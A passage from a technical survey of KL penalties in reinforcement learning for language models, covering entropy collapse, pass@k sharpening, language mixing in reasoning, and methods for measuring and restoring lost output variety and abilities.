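In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied the penalty in a setting small enough to analyse exactly. A planning problem is a network of points joined by one-way links. The model has to write a path from a start to a target, and many paths may be correct. With a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise, they prove that the basic policy gradient is the same as likelihood training on the correct paths the policy has just sampled. The advantage of policy gradient over ordinary fine-tuning is that the policy can discover correct paths that were not in the data.

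They also prove that, without a penalty, the policy's choices among valid next steps become less even on average, and that this continues after every training answer is correct. In the experiment, a one-layer network learned to find paths among 100 points. Without a penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on its training problems but eventually gave only one path for each, and its accuracy on new problems fell as variety disappeared. With a penalty, it kept many paths but solved fewer training problems, and a larger penalty strengthened both effects.

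The penalised policy chooses a next step in proportion to

π_ref(step) × exp(v/β)

where v is the probability that the step leads to a valid path. This is the tilted distribution again, applied to single steps. If the reference model gives a reasonable probability to every good step, the penalty keeps all of them in use. If it gives a good step very little, the penalty also limits how much that step can gain. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains the conflicting reports about the penalty, since it helps a capable starting model and holds back a weak one.

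The penalty holds back a weak model more when β is larger. Suppose the reference model gives 1% to the only good step and 99% to a dead end. The penalised optimum takes the good step only 7% of the time at β = 0.5, but 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1. The much smaller values used for reasoning models would hardly restrict even a poor starting model at the optimum, although they may still slow its training. Wang and colleagues started all their main runs from the same model, so their explanation for weak models rests on the formula rather than a direct comparison.

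### Entropy collapse

The early, steep fall in entropy that NVIDIA's researchers observed is common and is called entropy collapse. It stalls GRPO because when all the samples are alike, they earn the same reward and every advantage is zero.

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted the relation between a policy's accuracy R and its entropy H during training with a simple formula:

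R = b − a exp(H)

The constants a and b are positive and depend on the model and the data. Like perplexity, exp(H) is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. When entropy reaches zero, that number is 1, and the formula predicts a ceiling of b − a. If entropy starts at 0.6, the policy has made 57% of its possible gain when entropy falls to 0.3. On this account, a policy gains accuracy by reducing its entropy and stops improving when entropy reaches zero.

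As *PEAR* (2025) summarises the mechanism, updates lower entropy when they favour tokens with both a high probability and a high advantage. In the earlier example of outputs A, B and C, the wrong output C was the most likely at first, so the first update moved probability away from it and raised the entropy from 0.90 to 0.98. Once the correct output A was the most likely, the next update lowered the entropy to 0.89. A model that starts out mostly right will therefore lose entropy from the beginning.

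The fitted curve does not show that lost entropy is harmful, or that adding entropy would raise the ceiling. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, divide the entropy of whole responses into parts:

H = h(ρ) + ρ H₊ + (1 − ρ) H₋

Here ρ is the accuracy, H₊ is the entropy among correct responses, H₋ is the entropy among wrong ones, and h(ρ) is the uncertainty about whether a response is correct, which never exceeds 0.69. In their experiments, wrong responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Suppose H₊ is 20 and H₋ is 80. If accuracy rises from 30% to 80% and nothing else changes, total entropy falls from 62.6 to 32.5, even though the correct responses are as varied as before. Someone tuning the model who watched only total entropy would mistake this improvement for a collapse.

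The harmful part is a fall in H₊. Random sampling causes some of this fall, even when no response has an advantage. Suppose a policy gives two correct answers a probability of 0.5 each, and a chance update moves the first to either 0.6 or 0.4. Its average probability is still 0.5, but the entropy has fallen from 0.69 to 0.67 either way. Repeated updates lower the entropy further on average. Huang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, average entropy falls in this way when every response earns the same reward, and observed a decline even when every response earned −1. This may be why, in the experiment described earlier, a policy rewarded equally for writing 1 or 2 usually ended up writing only one of them.

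Their remedy, conditional KL, compares the policy with the reference model only among correct responses. For each correct response in a group, it takes the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's and subtracts the average log-ratio of the group's correct responses. If three correct responses have log-ratios of 3, 3 and 0, the differences are 1, 1 and −2, so the method penalises the first two and gives the third a bonus. An ordinary penalty would also oppose the general rise in the probability of correct responses, which training is meant to produce.

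They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. The model trained without a penalty was the most accurate on problems like those it had trained on, but its accuracy collapsed on a much harder competition set. Conditional KL gave higher accuracy than an ordinary penalty that preserved about as much variety among correct responses. This is the most direct evidence for separating the two kinds of entropy loss, but it comes from one small model. The method also needs at least two correct responses in a group, so it cannot help with the hardest problems.

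Lost entropy also affects how far users can trust a model's confidence. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were more poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less well.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

A model can become more accurate while solving fewer kinds of problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured this by comparing pass@k at small and large values of k. Two invented problems show how pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions:

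| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew to tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model of 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. The model trained with the *DAPO* recipe started far ahead of its original on the AIME, but the original eventually overtook it too.

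With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the chains of thought for the hardest problems each model had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The sample is small, but lucky guesses cannot explain much of the result on this set.

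Yue and colleagues conclude that this training raises the probability of solutions the original model could already produce, and adds no fundamentally new ways of reasoning. Researchers call this effect sharpening. In support, Yue and colleagues show that the original model assigns reasonable probabilities to the trained models' chains of thought.

The fall in pass@256 is surprising because an exact optimum, with or without a penalty, would raise the success rate on every training problem that the reference model can ever solve. The fall must therefore come from incomplete training or from poor generalisation to new problems. Hard problems get little direct training. If a model solves one 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 samples contain no correct answer and produce no gradient. *DAPO* leaves such groups out of its batches. Updates from easier problems can also change how the model handles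 the hard ones.

ProRL's developers replied that longer training on more varied tasks does extend what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the same side. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* gives some reason for caution in counting such gains. It reports a 54.8% improvement on logic puzzles, but the untuned model often failed easy ones because it put its answers in the wrong format. A model that never uses the required format scores zero in any number of attempts, even if its reasoning is sound, so learning the format looks like a new ability. The report also scored mathematics and code by accuracy on single attempts, so its results cannot settle the question about large k.

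The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. Raising a model's success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in two adds no solution that the original model could not produce, but few users would have seen that solution before the training. For someone tuning a model, which problems it gets better at solving matters more than whether the ability is called new.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, show how to direct the training towards hard problems by changing the penalty. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A small increase in p raises this by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much. Maximising pass@k with a penalty of β therefore has the same optimum as maximising ordinary accuracy with a different penalty for each problem:

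β / [k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹]

where p is the success rate at the optimum. For k = 4, a problem with a 10% success rate gets a penalty of 0.34β, and one with a 90% rate gets 250β. The policy thus has little to gain from perfecting easy problems.

The tuner can estimate these penalties once, from samples of the reference model. Matrenok and colleagues report that this method matched one that optimises pass@k directly, while generating far fewer samples. The method needs a nonzero penalty, because at β = 0 the optimum for every problem is to be correct every time. It also does not change the relative probabilities of the correct answers to a problem, so it does not replace conditional KL for someone who wants several different solutions.

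### Mixed languages and illegible reasoning

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with verifiable rewards and no supervised fine-tuning. The model's chains of thought mixed languages and were hard to read. For DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

Such mixing occurs mostly in the part of the response that the reward does not cover. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that final answers tended to stay in the language of the question, while the reasoning mixed languages more as problems got harder. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) followed one small model through training on a verifiable reward. The paper's measure of mixing rose from 25% to 100% on English mathematics problems. Within groups of responses, those that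 mixed languages scored higher on average, so GRPO reinforced them.

That explains how the habit spread in that model, but it doesn't show whether switching languages helps the model reason. Two other studies disagree. *Logic-RL* (2025) found that responses with mixed languages did significantly worse on logic puzzles, while *x1* (2026) found the opposite on multilingual mathematics. On its harder test, responses that mixed languages more than before had a net gain of 0.85%, against 0.11% for those that mixed less. On its easier test, the gains were closer, at 0.26% and 0.21%. All three studies report correlations, and mixed responses may also differ in length or method, either of which could account for their scores. A better test would force a model to switch or not to switch at the same point in a solution. The small loss from DeepSeek's language reward is some evidence that mixing helps,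 but any additional reward competes with accuracy to some extent.

A small KL penalty will not stop a model from switching languages mid-answer if switching improves accuracy even slightly. Suppose the reference model switches at some point with probability 0.001, and the policy learns to do so every time. This adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.007, so if a correct answer earns a reward of 1, switching increases the net reward when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.7 percentage points. At β = 0.1, it would have to raise that chance by more than 69 points, but a penalty that large also discourages useful changes.

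*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured this trade-off for legibility in general, by testing whether a weaker model, the frozen checkpoint from before reward training, can follow the trained model's reasoning and take over a partly written solution. With β = 0.001, the trained model was no more legible to the weaker model than one trained without a penalty. With β = 0.1, its text was the most predictable to the weaker model, but its own accuracy fell by more than five percentage points, and accuracy after a handover was the lowest of the methods compared. The paper proposes having the two models write solutions together during training and share the reward, so that reasoning the weaker model cannot use receives less reward.

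Legibility to a weaker model is only a proxy for legibility to people, who may be confused by text that another network can continue. The result still shows why the KL penalty is a crude way to keep reasoning readable. The penalty depends on how improbable a change was, not on whether it makes the reasoning harder to read. Someone who needs readable reasoning should reward it directly, as DeepSeek did, and accept a small loss in accuracy.

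### When each choice is supported

Dropping the penalty is reasonable when the check uses independent answers, the starting model is pretrained and rarely succeeds, and users want one correct answer at a time. The run then needs another safeguard against early entropy collapse, such as Clip-Higher, and a separate reward for the reasoning text if anyone will read it.

A penalty of about 0.0001 is the better default for a model that already reasons well, especially in a long run or one that has proved unstable. If the divergence jumps or held-out scores fall, the tuner can return to the last good checkpoint and use it as the new reference model.

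If users will draw many samples or need several different solutions, the quantities to protect are the variety among correct answers and the range of problems the model can solve, not total entropy. Conditional KL targets the variety, and penalties adjusted to each problem's difficulty help preserve the range. Both methods are new enough that a tuner should run an ordinary small penalty alongside them.

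A larger penalty is justified mainly when the check is unreliable, for example when a learned model judges the answers. Even then, the penalty can only slow the exploitation of a bad check, so improving the check takes priority.

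## Checking what the model has kept and restoring what it has lost

Neither the proxy reward nor the training loss shows what a policy has lost, so developers have to measure it separately. The most useful order is to measure response quality first, because the other results matter only if people prefer the tuned model, and to finish with abilities that the reward never covered. Every measurement needs a baseline from the reference model on the same prompts and at the same sampling temperature.

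### Judgements of quality and distance from the reference model

People who don't know which model wrote which response compare the policy with the reference model. The win rate is

(wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

A win rate measured over 400 comparisons has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Human judgement takes a lot of time. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* by Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), five native speakers of Norwegian each needed 15 to 20 hours to choose the more fluent text in 300 pairs. The researchers also trained an automatic scorer, which agreed with the speakers' consensus in 85.5% of clear cases, compared with 83.2% for individual speakers. After a test like this, an automatic judge can handle the frequent checks, provided it does not share the reward model's errors. A win rate cannot reveal distribution collapse, because each comparison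 includes only one response from each model.

The KL divergence per response is the average, over the policy's samples, of

Σₜ log [π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

Dividing the divergence per response by the average number of tokens gives the divergence per token. A tuner needs both figures. The divergence per response can rise simply because responses get longer. At 0.05 nats per token, it doubles from 20 to 40 nats when responses grow from 400 to 800 tokens. The divergence per token can make a large change at a single point look small. The switch of language described earlier added 6.9 nats, which is only 0.007 nats per token over a response of 1,000 tokens.

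Some divergence is necessary for any improvement. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives a formula that separates this part when responses are either correct or wrong:

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = z log(z/α) + (1 − z) log[(1 − z)/(1 − α)] + z K₊ + (1 − z) K₋

Here z is the reference model's accuracy, α is the policy's, and K₊ and K₋ are the forward divergences among correct and among wrong responses. If accuracy rises from 30% to 80%, the first two terms come to 0.58 nats. A policy with a forward divergence of 20 nats has therefore changed mostly in ways that the higher accuracy did not require.

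The divergence also depends on the prompts used to measure it. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a penalty computed on the current task prevents forgetting only if the new prompts are similar enough to the old ones. The tuner should therefore measure divergence on ordinary user prompts as well. *TMS* (2026) proves that, for any score between 0 and 1, the average on a set of prompts can change by at most the average of √(2 KL) on those prompts. This limit is 0.2 at 0.02 nats and 1 at 0.5 nats, where it no longer rules out any change. A very small divergence on old prompts is therefore good evidence that the policy has kept its abilities on those prompts, but a large divergence does not show that it has lost them.

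### Predictability, entropy and repetition

The average log-probability per token of the policy's text under the reference model measures how typical the text is of that model's output. By the earlier split of the KL penalty, this average equals −(entropy of the policy + KL), both measured per token.

If the reference model has an entropy of 2.0 nats per token, its own samples have an average log-probability of −2.0 per token. It is a warning sign if the policy's samples average −3.0 under the reference model, which means the text is unusually improbable, or −1.0, which means the policy has shifted to very predictable text. A high log-probability doesn't prove that text is fluent, because greedy decoding from GPT-2 produced repetitive loops that were far more predictable than human writing.

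The tuner estimates entropy by averaging −log π over the tokens the policy generates. A fall in entropy can be harmless if the policy has only stopped giving wrong answers, as the work on reasoning models showed. Entropy also measures variety in wording rather than meaning, so a policy that tells the same story in a hundred phrasings can keep a high entropy.

The repetition rate is

1 − (distinct four-word phrases / all four-word phrases)

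within each response. It finds loops and padding. Longer texts naturally repeat more phrases, so the tuner should compare responses cut to the same length. The rate misses an idea repeated in new words, and it misses an opening sentence that the policy uses once in every response.

### Variety within and across prompts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, separated two kinds of variety. For each of N prompts, they sampled a set Oᵢ of 16 responses and applied a diversity measure D:

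within prompts = (1/N) Σ D(Oᵢ)

across prompts = D(one response from each of the N prompts)

If a model gives each question its own fixed, suitable answer, its outputs don't vary within a prompt but vary widely across prompts. A model with low variety across prompts produces much the same kind of text whatever the user asks.

The table lists four choices of D. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate network computes to represent a text's meaning.

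| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct phrases | Number of distinct phrases / number expected if words came at random from the vocabulary | The same idea in different words |
| Embedding distance | 1 − average cosine similarity between pairs | Differences of viewpoint on one topic |
| Logical diversity | 1 − average of [P(entailment) − P(contradiction)] between pairs | Whether contradictions are real alternatives or confusion |
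| Vendi score | exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ) | The same differences as the embeddings it uses |

The λᵢ in the Vendi score are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise similarities, divided by the number of responses. The score is an effective number of different responses. If 16 responses form four unrelated groups of four identical texts, the score is 4.

Nonsense can score well on measures of variety because random texts have little in common. The tuner should therefore also measure variety among acceptable responses alone. This requires using the same number of acceptable responses for every model, because a Vendi score cannot exceed the number of texts it is computed on.

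### Calibration and tasks outside the training set

To measure calibration, the tuner groups answers by the model's confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each group b:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in the group and n is the total. If 100 answers have a confidence of 90% and 70 of them are correct, that group's gap is 20 points. The confidence can be the probability the model assigns to its answer, or the share of its samples that agree. This measure detects overconfidence, but not whether confidence is higher for good answers than for bad ones. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and has 60% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero.

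Agreement between samples can be misleading. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested models on questions built around common misconceptions, and the most frequent of 16 sampled answers was correct less often than a single greedy answer.

The last check covers tasks that had no part in the reward training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) used six public benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, programming and following instructions. Giving the policy and the reference model the same questions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the policy fails 80 that the reference model answered correctly and solves 50 that the reference model failed. The net change is −3 points, with a standard error of √(80 + 50)/1,000, or about 1.1 points. The 80 new failures are worth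 reading because gains in one skill can offset the loss of another in the net score. Some failures may only be a change of answer format, which the tuner can check by adding an example of the required format to the prompt.

### An invented run

Suppose a developer tunes a story-writing assistant against a learned reward model and saves five checkpoints. The numbers in this table are invented. Each win rate comes from 400 comparisons with the reference model.

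| | Reference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Win rate | – | 58% | 64% | 65% | 58% | 41% |
| Tokens per response | 200 | 200 | 210 | 220 | 280 | 340 |
| KL per token | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| KL per response | 0 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 45 | 119 |
| Log-probability per token under the reference model | −2.00 | −1.96 | −1.88 | −1.49 | −1.26 | −0.95 |
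| Entropy per token | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.85 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Repeated four-word phrases | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| Vendi score, 16 responses to one prompt | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Vendi score, 8 acceptable responses to one prompt | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Embedding distance across prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Calibration error, in points | 4 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 22 |
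| Accuracy on other tasks | 62% | 62% | 61% | 60% | 54% | 52% |

The developer should stop at checkpoint 2. Its responses are slightly less varied overall than before training, but the acceptable ones are almost as varied, so training has mostly removed bad stories.

Checkpoint 3 shows distribution collapse without over-optimisation. Readers like its stories about as much as those of checkpoint 2 (the one-point difference is well within the noise), but the effective number of acceptable stories per prompt has dropped from 4.0 to 2.6. Calibration has also worsened. A more accurate reward model would not correct this, because readers still approve of the individual stories.

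By checkpoint 4, the model is over-optimised. Its proxy reward has risen but its win rate has fallen, and its stories have grown longer and more repetitive. It has also forgotten some of what it knew, with accuracy on other tasks eight points below the reference model's. By checkpoint 5, readers prefer the untuned model.

The log-probability under the reference model rises throughout, so a developer who used it to measure fluency would have chosen the worst checkpoint. If 64% is not good enough, the developer can read the highest-scoring stories from checkpoint 4, correct the reward and resume from checkpoint 2.

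### Which stage of training reduces variety?

Variety can disappear before reward training starts, and a penalty for moving away from the reference model then keeps the outputs narrow. Early evidence, however, suggested that variety was lost during reward training. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it with PPO, using a learned reward model and a KL penalty of β = 0.05. For comparison, they selected the best of 16 samples from the fine-tuned model. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones.

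PPO gave better summaries than supervised fine-tuning alone, both of Reddit posts and of news articles, which none of the models had trained on. Quality dropped about as much from posts to articles for every method, so reward training did not transfer better in this task. It did transfer better in a separate test of following instructions with several steps.

PPO also greatly reduced the variety of outputs for the same prompt, as measured by distinct phrases and embedding distance. Variety across prompts fell less, and logical diversity hardly changed. Best-of-16 outputs varied across prompts about as much as the fine-tuned model's, or more, so the loss of variety across prompts came from PPO training rather than simply from using a reward model.

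Increasing β lowered both the quality of the summaries and their variety within prompts. In theory, variety should eventually recover, because the exact optimum approaches the fine-tuned model as β grows. Something in the training process must have prevented this over the range that Kirk and colleagues tried. They studied variety only in summarisation, because their measures showed no meaningful difference for the longer answers of instruction-following models.

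Karouzos and colleagues tracked variety across more training stages in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from each stage. The study compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, sampling 16 responses per prompt. The table shows changes in embedding distance as percentages of the pretrained model's value.

| Series | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reward training | Variety left |
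|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their variety during fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two teacher models. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on data from several sources, which typically restored 40% of the variety the Think model had lost. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore reduce or restore variety, probably depending on how varied its data are.

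The small changes during reward training do not show that this stage is harmless, because the Think series had little variety left to lose. On school mathematics problems, reward training of the Instruct model removed 37% of the pretrained model's variety. The RL-Zero models, trained on rewards directly after pretraining, kept more variety but solved only 50–61% of those problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that leaving out the KL penalty helped to preserve variety, but they had no run with the penalty for comparison.

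Part of the loss of variety was an improvement, because the models stopped giving wrong answers. Among correct responses, 83% of the loss remained for following instructions, 57–64% for mathematics, and 38% and under 10% on two programming tests. Responses also became more alike in meaning while their wording stayed varied, so counting phrases alone can make variety appear to increase. On story prompts, the Think model's score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but its embedding distance, which measures difference in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

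When the researchers made the Think models skip their reasoning, the variety of their answers hardly changed and accuracy fell by up to 32%. The loss of variety also made repeated sampling less useful. On the school mathematics problems, taking the majority of 16 answers raised the pretrained model's accuracy by 24%, but Think's by only 0.4%.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found similar damage from every method they tried. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, then tested whether the models could still answer from the other side when told to, an ability they call steerability. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement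 learning to Llama-3.1.

All three methods made the favoured side dominant and reduced steerability, even on topics outside the training data. For the two methods with a KL penalty, a weaker penalty reduced steerability further. In most failures, the models could no longer recognise which answer belonged to the other side.

In fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models, recognition and steerability had both fallen to near zero, but a few updates on questions only about which answer matched which side raised both above 90%. The models largely kept their usual preference. The recognition questions resembled the steering prompts, so some of this recovery may be transfer between similar tasks. Even so, the quick recovery suggests that the models had lost access to the other view rather than all knowledge of it. Real training combines many aims, so a deployed model would probably lose less.

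In these studies, variety falls when a model trains hard on a narrow signal, whether a reward or the writing of two teachers, so the loss can happen at more than one stage of training. Anyone tuning a model should therefore measure variety in the pretrained model and again after supervised fine-tuning, before choosing a reference model.

Dierking and colleagues also propose adding a penalty on how often each view appears. If p is the share of a view under the ordinary KL-penalised optimum, q is its target share and κ is the weight of the new penalty, the new share is proportional to

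p^(β/(β + κ)) × q^(κ/(β + κ))

Suppose one view has a share of 99% and the target is 50%. Its share falls to 91% if κ equals β, and to 61% if κ is nine times β. Within each view, the relative probabilities of responses stay the same. The developer has to choose the targets, and a language model has to classify each response by the view it expresses. The method has so far had only a preliminary test in two settings.

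### Continuing to train on the original data

A tuner can protect old abilities by continuing to train on the data that taught them. InstructGPT's developers added the likelihood of pretraining text to the objective:

J_β(π) + γ E[log π(x)]

Here x is a text from the pretraining corpus and γ is the weight of the new term. According to the RLHF Book, the term was meant to reverse the drops in public benchmark scores mentioned at the start. It amounts to a forward KL divergence from the corpus, so it strongly penalises the model for losing anything the corpus contains. In the summarisation experiment described earlier, mixing in task data in a similar way kept the summaries readable.

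Every pretraining text needs its own pass through the network, so an equal mixture roughly doubles the computation for updates, though not for sampling. The method also needs the corpus, which the developers of many open models do not publish. It does not protect what the model learned after pretraining, such as how to answer a question, and it reinforces any prejudice or falsehood in the corpus that the reward was meant to correct. Developers without the corpus can instead train on stored answers from the reference model, as described earlier, which also protects skills learned after pretraining.

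### Averaging the weights

Another way to recover lost abilities is to move the policy's parameters part of the way back after training:

θ_new = θ_ref + λ(θ − θ_ref)

At λ = 0 the averaged model is the reference model, and at λ = 1 it is the tuned policy. For small changes, the gain in reward grows in proportion to λ, while the KL divergence grows with the square of λ because its minimum is at λ = 0. Halving the change so keeps about half of the gain with a quarter of the divergence. A larger β offers much the same trade-off, but averaging lets a tuner try ten values of λ after a single training run. It requires only storing both sets of parameters and testing each average.

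The calculation holds only near the reference model. After a long run, the network halfway between the reference and tuned models may be worse than either, and the formula does not distinguish harmful changes from the improvement that the reward produced. The size of the parameter change is also a poor guide to forgetting. In a small experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, three measures of parameter change explained only 34–58% of the variation in forgetting. The tuner therefore has to run the full set of measurements on each averaged model, including a check that the original fault has not returned.

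### Learning from the model's own samples

Training on a model's own samples tends to cause less forgetting than training on text from other sources. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at the same performance on the new task. GRPO left scores on older tasks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

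To find out why, they trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then taught it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies were perfectly accurate. The forward KL divergence from the original network, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while reverse KL explained 93%. For the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

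The researchers then worked out which set of correct labels was closest to the original network's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from the model it produces, which is usually close to the original because training reinforces answers that the policy already gives.

In a further test on the chemistry task, training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that used both good and bad examples from elsewhere behaved like supervised fine-tuning. These results showed that negative feedback was not the reason GRPO preserved old abilities. Someone fine-tuning a model can therefore get much of the benefit without reinforcement learning by training on the model's own correct answers, unless the model almost never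 succeeds.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradients reach the fully accurate policy with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the starting point. They model training as a series of exact projections, which ordinary gradient steps do not complete. In the earlier example with two correct outputs, A and B, the closest accurate policy would keep A three times as likely as B, but two updates raised the ratio to 5.1. On-policy training can therefore preserve accuracy on old tasks and still reduce the variety of outputs.

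The link between divergence and forgetting is also an observed pattern that may not always hold. *Denser ≠ Better* has to assume it, and Shenfeld and colleagues cannot explain the mechanism and did not test the largest models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found an exception in a simulation, where supervised fine-tuning could forget less than reinforcement learning if the starting distribution had a single peak. Reinforcement learning preserved more when the distribution had several peaks, which is probably closer to a language model.

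Samuel and colleagues used on-policy training to keep a model fluent in Norwegian, for which they had no instruction data written by native speakers. They started with a model pretrained on Norwegian text and briefly fine-tuned it on 1,000 English conversations to teach it the chat format. They then trained it with a KL penalty on its own Norwegian responses, which another language model judged. They trained a second version directly on machine-translated responses.

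Native speakers preferred the on-policy model's fluency to the translation-trained model's in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half, and to the judge model's in 91.8%. Training with each of eight judges, some very poor at writing Norwegian, produced a fluent policy, with automatic scores of 92 to 94. The correlation between a judge's fluency and its policy's fluency was only 0.07. A reward can therefore improve other qualities without teaching the policy the judge's bad style, because the policy never trains on the judge's text.

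Even a little translated text reduced fluency, with the final score falling from 94.2 to 91.0 when the researchers translated the 1,000 starting conversations into Norwegian. The experiment does not show how much the on-policy sampling contributed, because the KL penalty also protected fluency and no version learned from responses written by native speakers. The method also needs a fluent starting model, and training requires running a policy, a reference model and a judge.

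Recent recipes for models that use tools over many steps rely more heavily on on-policy sampling. The RLHF Book reports that GLM-5 dropped the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 use no reference model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it. These recipes instead limit how far the policy moves from the slightly older version that generated its training samples. The policy can still drift slowly, as it can with a regularly refreshed reference model, so the developer still needs to repeat the tests on older tasks throughout the run.
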